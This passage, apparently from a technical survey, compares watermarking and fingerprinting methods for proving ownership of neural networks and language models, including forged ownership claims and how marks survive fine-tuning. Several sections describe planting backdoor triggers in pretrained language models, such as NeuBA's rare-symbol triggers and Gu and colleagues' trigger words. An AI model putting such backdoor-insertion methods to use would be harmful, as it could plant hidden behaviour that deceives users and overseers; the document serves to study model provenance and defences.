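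GaussMark, which Block and colleagues published in 2025, adds random noise to some of the model's weights. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, describe its test as a measurement of how the noise changes the probability that the model assigns to a text. If $\epsilon_i$ is the noise on weight $w_i$ and the noise is small, the change for a text $x$ is approximately

$$\log p_{w+\epsilon}(x) - \log p_w(x) \approx \sum_i \epsilon_i \, \frac{\partial \log p_w(x)}{\partial w_i}$$

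For a text unrelated to the marked model, the terms are as likely to be negative as positive and mostly cancel. The marked model's noise makes some words slightly more likely, so the sum tends to be positive for texts that model generates. Bakshi and colleagues complain that GaussMark is hard to set up. The owner has to find which weights to change, and by how much, for each model, and a poor choice either spoils the text or leaves too weak a trace.

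OpenStamp changes only the last layer, called the unembedding layer, which turns the final activations $h$ into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The owner adds a fixed matrix to this layer's weights:

$$\Delta W = G\,S\,P$$

The three parts act on $h$ from right to left. $P$ maps the activations into a space where sentences with similar meanings lie close together. $S$ uses the position in that space to choose one of a fixed number of secret word lists. $G$ raises the scores of the tokens on the chosen list. Because the choice depends on meaning, a paraphrase should select much the same list as the original sentence, so rewording the text is less likely to remove the watermark.

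To test a text of $T$ tokens, the owner compares two models, the marked one and the original:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{p_{\text{marked}}(x_t)}{p_{\text{original}}(x_t)}$$

Each probability depends on the tokens that come before $x_t$. Suppose the marked model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.30, 0.12 and 0.05, and the original model gives them 0.20, 0.10 and 0.06. The logarithms of the ratios are 0.41, 0.18 and −0.18, and their average is about 0.14. Three tokens are too few to tell whether the mark is present, but a positive average over a few hundred is good evidence that it is. The owner doesn't need to know the prompt that produced the text.

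The verifier needs the owner's original and watermarked models, but no access to the suspect model. The original last layer has to stay private, because anyone with both versions of the layer could subtract one from the other and recover the mark. This rules out the method for models whose original weights are already public. It also means outsiders can't run the test themselves, so Bakshi and colleagues suggest that the developer offer it as an online service. A court would have to trust that service or send an expert to inspect it.

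Bakshi and colleagues report that OpenStamp detects at least 99% of marked texts while wrongly flagging 1% of unmarked texts. On one of their text collections, GaussMark's average detection rate was 64% for one model and 40% for the other. They ran this comparison themselves, and the GaussMark results varied a lot between runs. That variation fits their complaint about GaussMark's settings, but it may also mean that better settings exist.

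Some changes to a model make its watermark much harder to detect. Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2027), in *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*, put the OpenStamp watermark into Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B and tested passages of 64 tokens. They still detected between 85.6% and 94.8% of the passages after storing the weights at lower precision or setting 30% of them to zero. After 500 steps of fine-tuning with a small adapter, they detected only 28.8% for one model and 11.6% for the other.

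That is a serious weakness, since fine-tuning is one of the first things people do with a published model. But sixty-four tokens is only a short paragraph, and an owner who can query a service freely can collect far more text. If some of the trace survives, a longer sample should make it detectable. Shekhar and colleagues also point out that the score assumes a particular way of picking words from the model's probabilities. An owner testing someone else's service may not know which method or settings the host uses.

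### Naming the customer who leaked a copy

In a case like Mistral's, the developer already knows whose model it is and wants to know which customer leaked it. A watermark that is the same in every copy can't be used to identify the customer, but PPMoE's customer codes can, and Liu and colleagues provide three ways to read them.

The owner can watch which experts a triggered copy selects. The owner can also check the attention weights without using triggers, by finding the combination of stored weight changes that best explains those weights. If only the output probabilities are available, the owner looks for the effect of the altered routing on them. Like SEAL, this last method needs numbers that a host may choose not to provide.

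Two customers can also work together by averaging the weights of their copies. If their codes differ at all eight positions, the averaged model contains two half-strength symbols at each position. The owner can see both symbols, but can't tell which symbols from different positions belong to the same code. The symbols fit $2^8 = 256$ codes, and if the owner has handed out every possible code, 254 of those codes belong to innocent customers.

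To deal with this, Liu and colleagues choose their codes in the manner of Tardos codes, a method from work on tracing pirated media. The owner uses only a small random selection of the possible codes, so that a mixture is likely to resemble the codes of the people who made it more than anyone else's. Protecting against larger groups requires longer codes or fewer customers, so the 1.7 million combinations are an upper limit, and an owner who worries about collusion can serve far fewer customers.

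Even from a correct reading, the owner learns only which customer's copy got out and where to start asking, not who was responsible. An employee may have leaked it, as happened at Mistral's customer, or an intruder may have stolen it from the customer's servers.

### What the MPAI specification covers

There are many ways to mark and check a model, so two parties to a dispute might not agree on how to perform the test. In May 2026 MPAI published *Neural Network Watermarking – Technologies*, which gives a general procedure for describing tracing methods and applies the tests from MPAI's earlier standard to three of them. For each method, it defines the key and how to embed and detect the mark, then reports the effect on the model's performance, the resistance to changes and the computation required.

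| Method | Secret key | How the verifier checks it | Added training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-Constraint Traceability | A list of weight positions | Compares the values at those positions with stored ones | None |
| Regularization Term Watermarking, after Uchida and colleagues | A matrix | Reads the bits from one layer and counts the errors | 17% |
| Trigger-Based Watermarking, after Adi and colleagues | Images and their chosen labels | Counts matching answers and requires more than 40% | 63% |

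The first method can serve as a watermark, if the owner replaces the weights at the secret positions with chosen values, or as a fingerprint, if the owner just records the weights already there. Several parties, such as the designer, the company that trained the network and the distributor, can also add their own marks to the same network.

The 63% for triggers is hard to reconcile with Adi and colleagues' recipe, which adds only two images to every 100. It probably reflects MPAI's implementation and settings more than trigger sets in general. Either way, the overhead falls on the owner during training, and the verifier only has to run the trigger images through the model once.

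The specification includes only networks that process images, so it offers no agreed test for a language model. It also leaves out cryptographic tools. Two experts who follow it should be able to agree on whether a key matches a model, but they would need another procedure to establish when the owner made the key, or to check the key without seeing it. Anyone can propose an additional method by supplying MPAI with a full description, working software and the training details.

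## Can a match be forged or arise by chance?

Establishing that a key matches a model does not settle what the match proves, because an unrelated model will match part of any key by chance, and a dishonest claimant may have built the key to fit someone else's model.

### The odds for random labels and random bits

An unrelated ten-class model has a one in ten chance of matching each of 100 random trigger labels. The probability of at least $k$ matches among $n$ triggers is

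$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{n-i}$$

with $n = 100$ and $p = 0.1$. The binomial coefficient counts the ways to choose which $i$ triggers match. With only three triggers, the chance of at least two matches would be 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. The formula also works for a 256-bit message, with $n = 256$ and $p = 0.5$.

| Trigger labels matched, of 100 | Probability | Message bits matched, of 256 | Probability |
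|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 0.55 | 128 or more | 0.52 |
| 20 or more | 0.002 | 160 or more | 0.00004 |
| 30 or more | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 192 or more | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 40 or more | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 227 or more | 1.5 × 10⁻³⁹ |
| 93 or more | 8 × 10⁻⁸⁴ | 250 or more | 3 × 10⁻⁶⁶ |

About one unrelated model in 500 matches at least 20 of 100 ten-class triggers by chance, so an owner who scans 10,000 public models would expect about 20 false alarms at that threshold. MPAI's threshold for trigger sets is more than 40%, and luck is not a realistic explanation for a match that high. Message bits need a higher threshold because each one is easier to guess. A match on 75% of 256 bits is roughly as unlikely as a match on 40% of 100 ten-class triggers.

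Language-model triggers can use much lower thresholds because a model has thousands of possible replies. *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (2024) uses ten secret questions, each with an answer from a list of 256, and accepts a claim if two answers match. It puts the false-match rate at about 1 in 22,000, which corresponds to a 0.1% chance of matching each answer by chance. If that chance were 1 in 256, the rate would be about 1 in 1,500.

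### Why thresholds need measuring

The formula assumes that the matches are independent. This holds if each label is drawn at random, independently of the others. Each label then has a one in ten chance of matching an unrelated model's output, whatever that model tends to predict.

Counting trigger matches is not a safe test if all the triggers share one label. Suppose 100 noisy pictures are all labelled "frog", and each unmarked model puts all noisy pictures into a single class, which is equally likely to be any of ten. One model in ten will classify them as "frog" and match all 100 triggers. The average across models is still 10 matches, but no threshold can bring the false-match rate below 10%.

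Real models are less extreme, but they do tend to label the same inputs alike. On CIFAR-10, Lukas and colleagues measured the thresholds that give a 5% false-match rate. They were 0.15 for random labels, as the formula predicts, but 0.07 for pattern triggers and 0.49 for noise triggers. The low threshold for pattern triggers makes sense because an unmarked model will rarely label a cat with a white square in the corner as anything other than a cat.

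*DeepTracer* (2025) uses the independence assumption to argue that false matches are negligible, even though its triggers all share one target label. It also reports supporting experiments, which are better evidence than the independence argument when triggers share a label.

A threshold also has to be low enough to catch real copies. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways for a judge to set it. The first is to train unrelated models and use their highest score, which catches most copies but makes false claims easier. The second is to make copies of a marked model and use their lowest score, which protects people with unrelated models from false claims but misses damaged copies. The third is to average the two kinds of score. For Adi and colleagues' scheme on CIFAR-10, the first method gave a threshold of 10%, the second 48%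 and the third 29%.

Sometimes no threshold separates copies from unrelated models. Liu and colleagues also tested EWE, a watermark that ties the triggers to features of the ordinary data. On a set of face photographs, an unrelated model matched 3.7% of the triggers, while a copy matched 2.0%.

### False claims against independent models

All of these thresholds assume that the claimant chose the key honestly. Liu and colleagues asked whether a dishonest claimant could successfully claim ownership of a model unrelated to their own. They made this harder by requiring the claimant to commit to the key before the suspect model existed, so the claimant could not inspect or query it.

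The forgery relies on adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that a model misclassifies. Models trained separately for the same task often make the same mistakes on these inputs. A claimant can therefore register a trigger set made of adversarial examples and the wrong answers that many models are likely to give. An innocent developer's model will then give the registered answers too.

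Liu and colleagues tested four watermarks and two fingerprints. The watermarks were Adi and colleagues' scheme; EWE; DAWN, which gives wrong answers to a few of customers' queries; and a "blind" scheme, whose triggers look like ordinary pictures. The table shows the hardest setting, in which the two models had different designs and training data. Each cell gives the share of forged triggers that the innocent model matched, followed by the compromise and strict thresholds.

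| Scheme | CIFAR-10 | Ten ImageNet classes | Amazon Rekognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adi and colleagues | 94.3% (29.0, 48.0) | 72.6% (23.5, 32.0) | 68.4% (42.4, 59.0) |
| EWE | 69.3% (32.9, 64.0) | 87.6% (37.5, 63.0) | 68.0% (2.9, 2.0) |
| Blind watermark | 94.3% (61.5, 100) | 72.6% (65.0, 100) | 68.4% (55.5, 56.0) |
| DAWN | 69.3% (38.5, 76.0) | 87.6% (42.5, 82.0) | 68.0% (26.0, 45.0) |
| Fingerprint from adversarial examples | 94.3% (57.5, 87.0) | 72.6% (30.0, 46.0) | 68.4% (28.5, 36.0) |

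Amazon Rekognition is a commercial service that detects features of faces, and the researchers knew nothing about its design or training data. At the compromise threshold, the false claims succeeded against every scheme in every setting. Liu and colleagues say that only the blind watermark resisted them at the strict threshold, but by their own figures DAWN also resisted them in the hardest CIFAR-10 test. The blind watermark did so only on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, where its strict threshold was 100%. A threshold that high is hardly usable, since a thief would escape by changing a single trigger answer. On Rekognition, the blind watermark's strict threshold was 56%, and the false claim succeeded.

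The remaining fingerprint, dataset inference, tests whether a suspect model learned from the owner's training data. Even when claims were honest, it had trouble telling copies from unrelated models. On CIFAR-10, unrelated models scored as high as 90%, while real copies scored as low as 72.8%. *FIT-Print* (2025) later found that false claims also work against other fingerprinting methods, and proposed fingerprints aimed at a chosen target to counter them.

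The claimant's model can be less accurate than the suspect's. On CIFAR-10, a claimant's model with 75.0% accuracy beat the compromise thresholds against a suspect model with 86.3%. The claimant needs training data similar to the suspect's, so a model trained on rare or private data may be safer. All these tests used image classifiers, and the rates could be quite different for secret prompts in language models.

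### Fitting a key to a finished model

A claimant who can examine the suspect model before choosing a key can forge a match much more easily. This is clearest in parameter watermarks like Uchida and colleagues', where the verifier multiplies the weights by a secret matrix and reads the message from the signs of the results. For almost any set of weights, half of all possible matrix rows give a positive sum and half a negative one. For example, the weights 0.4, −0.2 and 0.1 give a 1 with the row (1, 0.5, −2) and a 0 with the row (−1, −0.5, 2). Someone who chooses the matrix after seeing the weights can therefore pick rows that produce any message.

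Choosing positions freely causes the same problem, because anyone with a copy of a public model can write down some of its weights and later present the list as a secret record.

Tests confirm that fitted keys can match perfectly. In *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification* (2019), Fan, Ng and Chan forged keys for a parameter watermark and a trigger set, and both forgeries scored 100%. Riaño, Abad and colleagues found the same problem with marks in internal activity in *MeMark* (2026). A fitted key matched all 32 bits of an unmarked network, while a random key that had not been fitted matched 13.

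*Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) considers a thief who has removed the owner's mark and then makes new triggers to suit the stolen model. On some of the models tested, only the thief's triggers matched, so the evidence supported the thief's claim of ownership instead of the owner's.

### What a dated commitment settles

A commitment published before the suspect model existed rules out any key fitted to that model later. It also settles most disputes between two people with valid keys, because only the owner could have committed before release. Liu and colleagues want the commitment to cover the claimant's name, the source model, the triggers and the labels. When they wrote, they knew of no model with a dated commitment, which leaves many published models open to the easier kind of forgery.

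The date must be compared with the right model. Suppose company A publishes a model, B fine-tunes it and publishes the result, and C fine-tunes B's version. Both A and B can find their marks in C's model. The Chain & Hash proposal gives priority to whoever can show a mark in the earliest public version, so A would win by finding its mark in B's model.

A claimant could fit a key to a popular public model, commit to the key, and falsely claim every model that other people later derive from the public one. The commitment would predate each suspect model. A judge can catch this by testing the key on the public model, where it should not match unless the claimant made that model too.

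*Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* suggests another test for rival claims, asking who can produce the unmarked original and a copy with only one mark. A thief who adds a second mark to a stolen copy can't do this. The thief could subtract the new mark and present the result as the original, but it would still contain the owner's mark. The test is less useful if the thief has removed the owner's mark. It may also fail against a fitted key, which could match the owner's unmarked original because the marked and unmarked weights are so similar.

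### Deriving the message from a hash

In *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, Yao, Song and Jin take away the claimant's freedom to choose a message and a matrix separately. The message $b$ is the hash of the secret matrix $K$:

$$b = H(K)$$

Changing one number in the matrix $K$ changes about half the bits of $b$, so a forger cannot gradually adjust $K$ until it produces a match.

The message $b$ also determines which weights the owner reads. The owner repeats $b$ along the list of weights and keeps only the weights that line up with a 1. With 16 weights and the message 1010, this keeps the odd-numbered ones. A second pass over those eight keeps numbers 1, 5, 9 and 13. The main image tests used four passes. After the last pass, the owner averages the remaining weights into a shorter list and reads it with $K$ in the usual way.

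This filter is necessary because a hash alone would not prevent forgery. If claimants could choose the positions, they could take whatever message the hash produced and then pick weights whose signs matched it.

Yao and colleagues require at least 88.29% of 256 bits to match, or 227 bits. Someone who tried a billion keys a second for a century would have a chance of about 5 in 10²¹ of finding one that passes. The threshold has to be high because if 160 bits were enough, about one key in 26,000 would pass, and a computer could try that many very quickly. However, the high threshold also means that an honest owner's claim fails once a copy has lost 30 bits.

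In their experiments, forged keys matched 100% of the bits in Uchida and colleagues' scheme and in a later scheme based on majority voting. Against the hashed filter, they matched 48.56% on CIFAR-10 and 49.41% on CIFAR-100, about what guessing would give. The comparison is uneven because the researchers optimised the forged keys for the two older schemes but tried only ten random keys against their own. The case for the hashed filter therefore depends mostly, and reasonably, on the strength of the hash function.

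Hashing can protect trigger sets in a similar way, if a single hash of all the inputs determines all the answers. The threshold also matters, because at Chain & Hash's false-match rate, a claimant who tried 22,000 sets of questions would expect about one to pass by chance.

A hash does not stop a thief from training a second valid mark into a stolen copy. Both marks would then match, so the judge would still need the dates to decide between them.

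### Passport layers

Fan and colleagues proposed making the model itself depend on the key. Many networks contain normalization layers that multiply each value by a scale $\gamma$ and add a shift $\beta$. In a passport layer, these two numbers come from a secret input $P$, the passport:

$$y = \gamma(P)\,x + \beta(P)$$

The model's accuracy drops without the right passport, so a claimant has to show a passport that makes the model perform well. This is much harder than finding a matrix that gives the right signs.

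Chen, Tian and colleagues forged passports in *Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes* (2023). They replaced the passport layers with small trainable components and found substitute passports using only a little training data. The attack works because a network can reach high accuracy with many different scales and shifts, so good performance is weak evidence that a passport is the original.

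*Hashed Watermark as a Filter* notes in its review of earlier work that later passport schemes add a hash link between the passport and the owner's message. Liu and colleagues point out that the attack was not tested against dated commitments. Requiring such a commitment would rule out a substitute passport found after the model's release, but the protection would then come mostly from the date.

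### Neutral triggers and unrelated test models

A dated commitment does not stop forgeries based on mistakes that models share, so Liu and colleagues suggest that the judge test the key on unrelated models. If those also match, the judge should reject the claim. This check still needs the dated commitment, because without one a claimant could tailor triggers to the suspect model alone. The unrelated models would then fail to match, just as they would for an honest owner.

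A claimant might also study the judge's models through repeated requests and then design triggers that don't match them, so the judge has to limit the number of claims or charge for them. Training several unrelated large language models for a court case would be far too expensive, so a judge would have to use public ones, some of which may share an ancestor with the suspect model.

Alternatively, the judge can choose the triggers. For a scheme like Adi and colleagues', the judge draws the images and random labels and gives them to the owner to embed. The claimant then can't select shared mistakes, so the simple formula applies again. However, every owner has to involve the judge before releasing a model, even though few models end up in a dispute. This approach also doesn't work for DAWN, whose triggers come from customers' queries.

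A cryptographic proof that the claimant followed the embedding procedure would not help prevent forgery with ordinary trigger sets. The claimant chooses the procedure's inputs, and can choose dishonest ones and then follow every later step correctly.

Developers can also protect their models by training them to resist adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, this cut the forged match from 94.3% to 32.5%, but it lowered accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%, and such training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training. The 32.5% match is still above the compromise threshold of 29% for Adi and colleagues' scheme, so the false claim would have succeeded under that scheme.

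### Which family is easier to forge?

The answer depends on what the judge requires.

| Rule of evidence | Forged trigger set | Forged parameter watermark |
|---|---|---|
| A match is enough | Easy for anyone who can query the suspect | Easiest of all for anyone who has the weights |
| The key must also be older than the suspect and its ancestors | Still possible through shared mistakes | Much harder, because the weights did not exist yet |
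| Unrelated models must also fail to match | Hard | Hard |
| The judge draws random labels, or a hash fixes the message and positions | Down to luck, if the threshold is high enough | Down to luck, if the threshold is high enough |

Without dates, parameter watermarks are easier to forge, since fitting a matrix to known weights takes only arithmetic and gives a perfect score. With a dated commitment, they become the harder kind to forge, because separately trained models often make the same mistakes, but there is no comparable reason for them to store the same numbers in the same places. None of these studies tested that difference directly, and some parameters are exceptions, such as the scales in normalization layers, which tend to be positive in most networks. A judge should therefore try a parameter key on unmarked models too, which takes very little computing once the weights are available.

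## Does the watermark keep working when the model is given a new task?

Many people download a trained network and adapt it to a new task. They usually replace its output layer with one that has the right number of classes, then continue training on their own data. The new output layer starts with random weights, while the inner layers, often called the backbone, start with their trained weights. A watermark survives this only if the part of the network that carries it is kept and the owner's test can still be applied to the new outputs.

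### A trigger set without its labels

Suppose someone retrains Adi and colleagues' ten-class classifier to distinguish cats from dogs. The trigger set labels one abstract image "automobile" and another "frog", but the new network can only output "cat" or "dog". Its inner layers may still respond unusually to the abstract images, but the owner can't predict which of the two new labels each image will get.

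Adi and colleagues expected their method to break when the number of classes changed, so they saved the original output layer and put it back on the retrained network before sending it the triggers.

| Marked on | Retrained on | Correct on the new task | Triggers matched with the original output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 (photographs in ten classes) | 81.87% | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | 77.3% | 62% |
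| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 90.53% | 24% |

The ImageNet layer has 1,000 classes, so an unrelated model would match only about one trigger in 1,000. The probability that it would match at least 24 of 100 triggers by chance, as this copy did, is about 7 × 10⁻⁵⁰. A fixed threshold such as MPAI's 40% would still miss the copy. A careful verifier would also attach the owner's output layer to unrelated networks to check that the layer doesn't produce matches by itself.

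The repair turns a black-box check into a white-box one, because the verifier needs the suspect model's weights to swap its output layer.

### Why a mark in the inner layers stays readable

A parameter watermark avoids the problem because reading it involves no outputs. In Uchida and colleagues' scheme, each bit is the sign of a weighted sum of one layer's weights. If retraining changes each weight $w_i$ by $\delta_i$, the sum becomes

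$$\sum_i X_{ji}(w_i + \delta_i) = \sum_i X_{ji}\,w_i + \sum_i X_{ji}\,\delta_i$$

The bit flips only if the second part has the opposite sign to the first and is larger in magnitude. The new task affects the reading only through the size and direction of the changes.

Multiplying the weights 0.4, −0.2 and 0.1 by the key row (1, 0.5, −2) and adding the results gives 0.1, which is positive, so the bit is 1. If retraining changes the weights by 0.02, −0.02 and 0.03, the sum falls to 0.05 and the bit stays at 1. Changes three times as large would take the sum to −0.05 and flip the bit. Trained weights are usually a good starting point for a new task, so retraining tends to change them only slightly. This is why the watermark survived retraining from 101 categories to ten without an error.

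The watermark is lost if the new user discards the layer that carries it. Uchida and colleagues chose convolutional layers partly for this reason, noting that people often discard fully connected layers during fine-tuning. (In a fully connected layer, which classifiers usually have near the end, every output depends on every input.) The watermark also can't be read if the user replaces the marked layer with one of a different width, because the key no longer has the right number of columns.

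### Trigger words for tasks the owner can guess

Users give language models new tasks particularly often. BERT, for example, turns a text into a list of numbers, and users add a small output layer that sorts these lists into whatever classes they need. The owner releases the model before users choose those classes.

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Watermarking Pre-trained Language Models with Backdooring*, design a watermark for tasks the owner expects the model to be used for. To mark BERT for judging film reviews, the owner first fine-tunes a copy on public reviews. The owner then inserts a rare word such as "cf" into negative reviews, labels them "positive", and trains only that word's row in the embedding table until the copy predicts that label. The owner then copies this row into the original BERT and releases the marked model. A review classifier that someone else builds from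 the marked model should react to "cf" in much the same way.

The watermark was tested on three datasets. IMDB contains film reviews. SNLI and PAWS contain sentence pairs, labelled in SNLI by whether one follows from the other and in PAWS by whether they mean the same thing. The table shows how often the trigger produced the chosen label after fine-tuning.

| The owner prepared for | IMDB | SNLI | PAWS |
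|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 99.89% | 11.27% | 21.30% |
| SNLI | 4.92% | 99.92% | 11.41% |
| PAWS | 17.56% | 7.02% | 67.39% |
| Several tasks at once | 95.18% | 98.78% | 75.86% |

The low figures are very weak evidence of a mark, since an unmarked classifier also mislabels some texts. To prepare for several tasks, the owner fine-tunes one copy for each, adds up the changes computed from each copy, and applies the total to a single shared row. This works well for those tasks, but Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the owner has to know them in advance.

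An owner can't easily tell in advance which tasks a mark will carry over to. On MNLI, another dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the success rate fell from nearly 100% to 6.95% after fine-tuning, even though the owner had prepared for that dataset. But a row prepared for news topics produced the chosen label on 95.82% of the SST-2 film-review sentences, more than the 92.00% for a row prepared on IMDB reviews.

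### Triggers tied to a fixed vector

NeuBA, a method from *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021), removes the need to guess. The paper presents it as an attack, but an owner could use it as a watermark. During pre-training on general data, NeuBA also trains the model to produce a particular vector, or list of numbers, whenever a certain rare symbol appears in the input. This stage involves no label.

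The new user's output layer turns that vector into a label. Suppose the vector is (1, −1) and the new layer's weights are (0.3, −0.1) for class A and (−0.2, 0.4) for class B. The scores are 0.4 and −0.6, so the trigger gives A. If the layer had started from different random weights, the same trigger might have given B. Training on the user's data does little to determine which label the trigger gives, because that data almost never contains the trigger.

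Zhang and colleagues therefore use six triggers with vectors far apart, so that each class is likely to have at least one trigger that leads to it. In the example, a second trigger with the vector (−1, 1) would give B. The owner can send the model a trigger alone to see which label it assigns, then insert the trigger into texts from other classes and count how many change to that label.

For BERT on three two-class tasks, between 91.9% and 100% of the texts changed. These are the best results for each label across five random starts, so a typical trigger would do worse. Zhang and colleagues warn that the method is hard to apply when a task has more classes than there are triggers. This matters less to an owner, who needs only one working trigger, than to an attacker, who may want to force every possible label. But an owner who tries six triggers also has six chances of falsely matching an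 unrelated model.

### Passthrough layers and the secret key

Masrani and colleagues watermark a trained language model by inserting extra layers between its existing ones. On ordinary text, each new layer should pass its input on unchanged, hence the name "passthrough". When the text contains a secret key, the model should give every token the same probability, so the watermark doesn't depend on any particular label or vector surviving.

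The key is a random string. In one example, a marked GPT-2 continued a prompt with a normal sentence, but produced a jumble of short words and punctuation when the prompt contained the key. A different random string did not have this effect.

The training loss has three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{predict}} + \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{i \in K} \operatorname{MSE}\big(z_{i-1}, \tilde z_{i-1}\big) + \lambda \operatorname{MSE}\Big(z_L, \tfrac{1}{|V|}\mathbf{1}\Big)$$

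MSE is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between two lists of numbers. $L_{\text{predict}}$ is the usual loss for predicting text, and it preserves the model's performance. The middle part compares the activations $z_{i-1}$ that enter the new layers at position $i$ with the activations $\tilde z_{i-1}$ that leave them, averaged over the set $K$ of positions where the owner has added layers. If 0.5 and −1.0 go in and 0.6 and −1.2 come out, the error is (0.01 + 0.04)/2 = 0.025. The model's own activations serve as the targets, so this part needs no labels.

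Both of these parts use ordinary text. The last part uses text with the key inserted at a random place. It pushes the final scores $z_L$ towards the same value for every token in the vocabulary $V$, which would make all tokens equally likely. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the keyed text.

BERT produces 768 activations instead of token scores, so the last part pushes each activation towards 1/768, or about 0.0013. This probably explains why the mark works with output layers added after the owner trained it. When the activations are this close to zero, a new output layer gives all the classes nearly equal scores. NeuBA's vectors, by contrast, lie far apart, and a new layer usually maps them to a definite label.

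For BERT, Masrani and colleagues train only the new layers, the last original layer and the output layer. Training takes 10,000 steps on BookCorpus, a collection of books that was also part of BERT's original training data. They also insert wrong keys into the ordinary text so that the model learns to respond only to the right one.

### Measuring the rise in entropy

Entropy measures how uncertain a set of probabilities is:

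$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

Entropy is zero when one answer is certain and highest when all answers are equally likely, where it equals the logarithm of the number of possible answers. To check a suspect model, the owner sends each prompt with and without the key. If the model generates text, the owner averages the entropy over the generated tokens. A prompt counts as a match if the key raises the entropy by at least a threshold $\gamma$, and the watermark accuracy is the share of prompts that match.

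Suppose the suspect model sorts reviews into two classes. Without the key, its probabilities for a review are 0.98 and 0.02, with an entropy of 0.10. With the key, they are 0.55 and 0.45, with an entropy of 0.69. The rise of 0.59 exceeds a threshold of 0.4, so this prompt is a match. The owner doesn't need to know what the two classes mean.

Prompts with an obvious answer work best, because their entropy starts low. Masrani and colleagues suggest asking for the first five prime numbers, for example. The owner can set the threshold by also sending wrong keys and finding the value that best separates their results from those of the correct key. If the service returns only text, the owner has to repeat each prompt many times to estimate the probabilities.

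The test can fail on a model that has barely started learning its new task. Its predictions already have high entropy on every input, so the key can't raise the entropy much further. In the BERT experiments, this lowered the watermark accuracy during the first three passes through the new data.

### BERT on seven datasets

Masrani and colleagues fine-tuned marked BERT models on seven datasets covering sentiment, topics, entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) and paraphrases. The table gives averages over all seven. A false positive here is a wrong key that passes the test on a marked model.

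| Method | Correct on the task | Watermark accuracy | False positives | Hours to embed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, one task | 93.5% | 0.273 | 0.073 | 1.13 |
| Gu and colleagues, two tasks | 93.5% | 0.357 | 0.075 | 6.11 |
| NeuBA, best of six triggers | 93.3% | 0.725 | 0.079 | 14.03 |
| High-entropy training, no added layers | 93.4% | 0.915 | 0.036 | 3.49 |
| One passthrough layer | 93.4% | 0.964 | 0.027 | 3.05 |
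| Three passthrough layers, at positions 1, 3 and 5 | 93.9% | 0.959 | 0.021 | 3.13 |
| Three passthrough layers, at positions 3, 5 and 8 | 93.6% | 0.970 | 0.053 | 3.13 |

Training the model to give high-entropy output instead of a fixed vector seems to matter much more than adding layers. The version without added layers trains all of BERT's existing weights to give high-entropy output, using the same loss without its middle part, and beats NeuBA by 19 points. The passthrough versions gain only another 4 to 6 points.

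Even that small gain comes mostly from one dataset. On 20 Newsgroups, which has only about 3,000 samples here, the version without added layers scored 0.630 and the passthrough versions scored between 0.826 and 0.991. Without this dataset, the averages would be 0.962 for the version without added layers and 0.966 to 0.981 for the passthrough versions. The passthrough versions also keep most of BERT's weights frozen and use an extra loss term, so the comparison can't show how much the added layers themselves contribute.

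Masrani and colleagues' figure of 0.273 for Gu and colleagues' method comes from a single-task mark prepared on PAWS. In the original tests, fine-tuning had weakened the mark most on PAWS and MNLI. The figure fairly shows what happens when an owner guesses the wrong task, but it is little evidence of what happens when the owner guesses correctly.

In Masrani and colleagues' results, no single version of their method matches their claim of more than 97% average watermark accuracy with fewer than 3% false positives. The version that reached 97.0% accuracy had a false-positive rate of 5.3%, and the two with rates below 3% reached 96.4% and 95.9%. NeuBA did better on MNLI and 20 Newsgroups, although they say their method outperforms the others on every task.

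They removed test prompts that an ordinary model found difficult or got wrong, which helps the entropy test. This is reasonable because a real owner can choose easy prompts too. Their false-positive rate has a more serious gap, since it covers only wrong keys on marked models. An owner in a dispute also needs to know how often the right key would raise the entropy of an unrelated model.

### The cost on GPT-2 and Llama 2

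Passthrough layers barely reduced BERT's performance, but they reduced the performance of models that generate text more. The table shows perplexity on WikiText, where lower is better, and scores on two reading comprehension tests.

| Model | Added layers | WikiText perplexity | BoolQ | SQuAD completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | None | 37.3 | 54.8% | 33.8% |
| GPT-2 | 1 | 45.6 | 37.8% | 32.5% |
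| GPT-2 | 3 | 44.6 | 48.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-2 | 5 | 51.8 | 13.5% | 31.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 8.71 | Not reported | 58.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1 | 9.82 | Not reported | 48.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 3 | 9.83 | Not reported | 43.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 5 | 9.88 | Not reported | 43.9% |

Masrani and colleagues describe the changes to GPT-2 as minimal. That is true of LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where accuracy rose slightly. It is hard to accept for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where the score of 13.5% is so far below guessing that the model had probably stopped answering in the expected form. Llama 2's drop of 10 to 15 points on SQuAD completion is also substantial. Adding five layers to a model that started with 12 must also slow down every query.

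The watermark accuracy on these models was at least 0.994, but that is little evidence that the watermark keeps working on a new task. Masrani and colleagues list fine-tuning settings only for BERT, so the GPT-2 and Llama scores appear to come from models that had not been fine-tuned for a new task.

### Pruning or deleting the added layers

Someone with the weights can spot the extra layers, so Masrani and colleagues also tried to damage them by fine-pruning. They removed the least active half of the neurons in the added layers, then briefly retrained those layers. On SST-2, at least 93.7% of the keyed prompts still passed. On 20 Newsgroups, the pass rate fell to 49.4% with one added layer. With layers at positions 1, 3 and 5, it was 72.9%, but wrong keys also passed 30.7% of the time. With layers at positions 3, 5 and 8, it was 86.4%, with few false positives.

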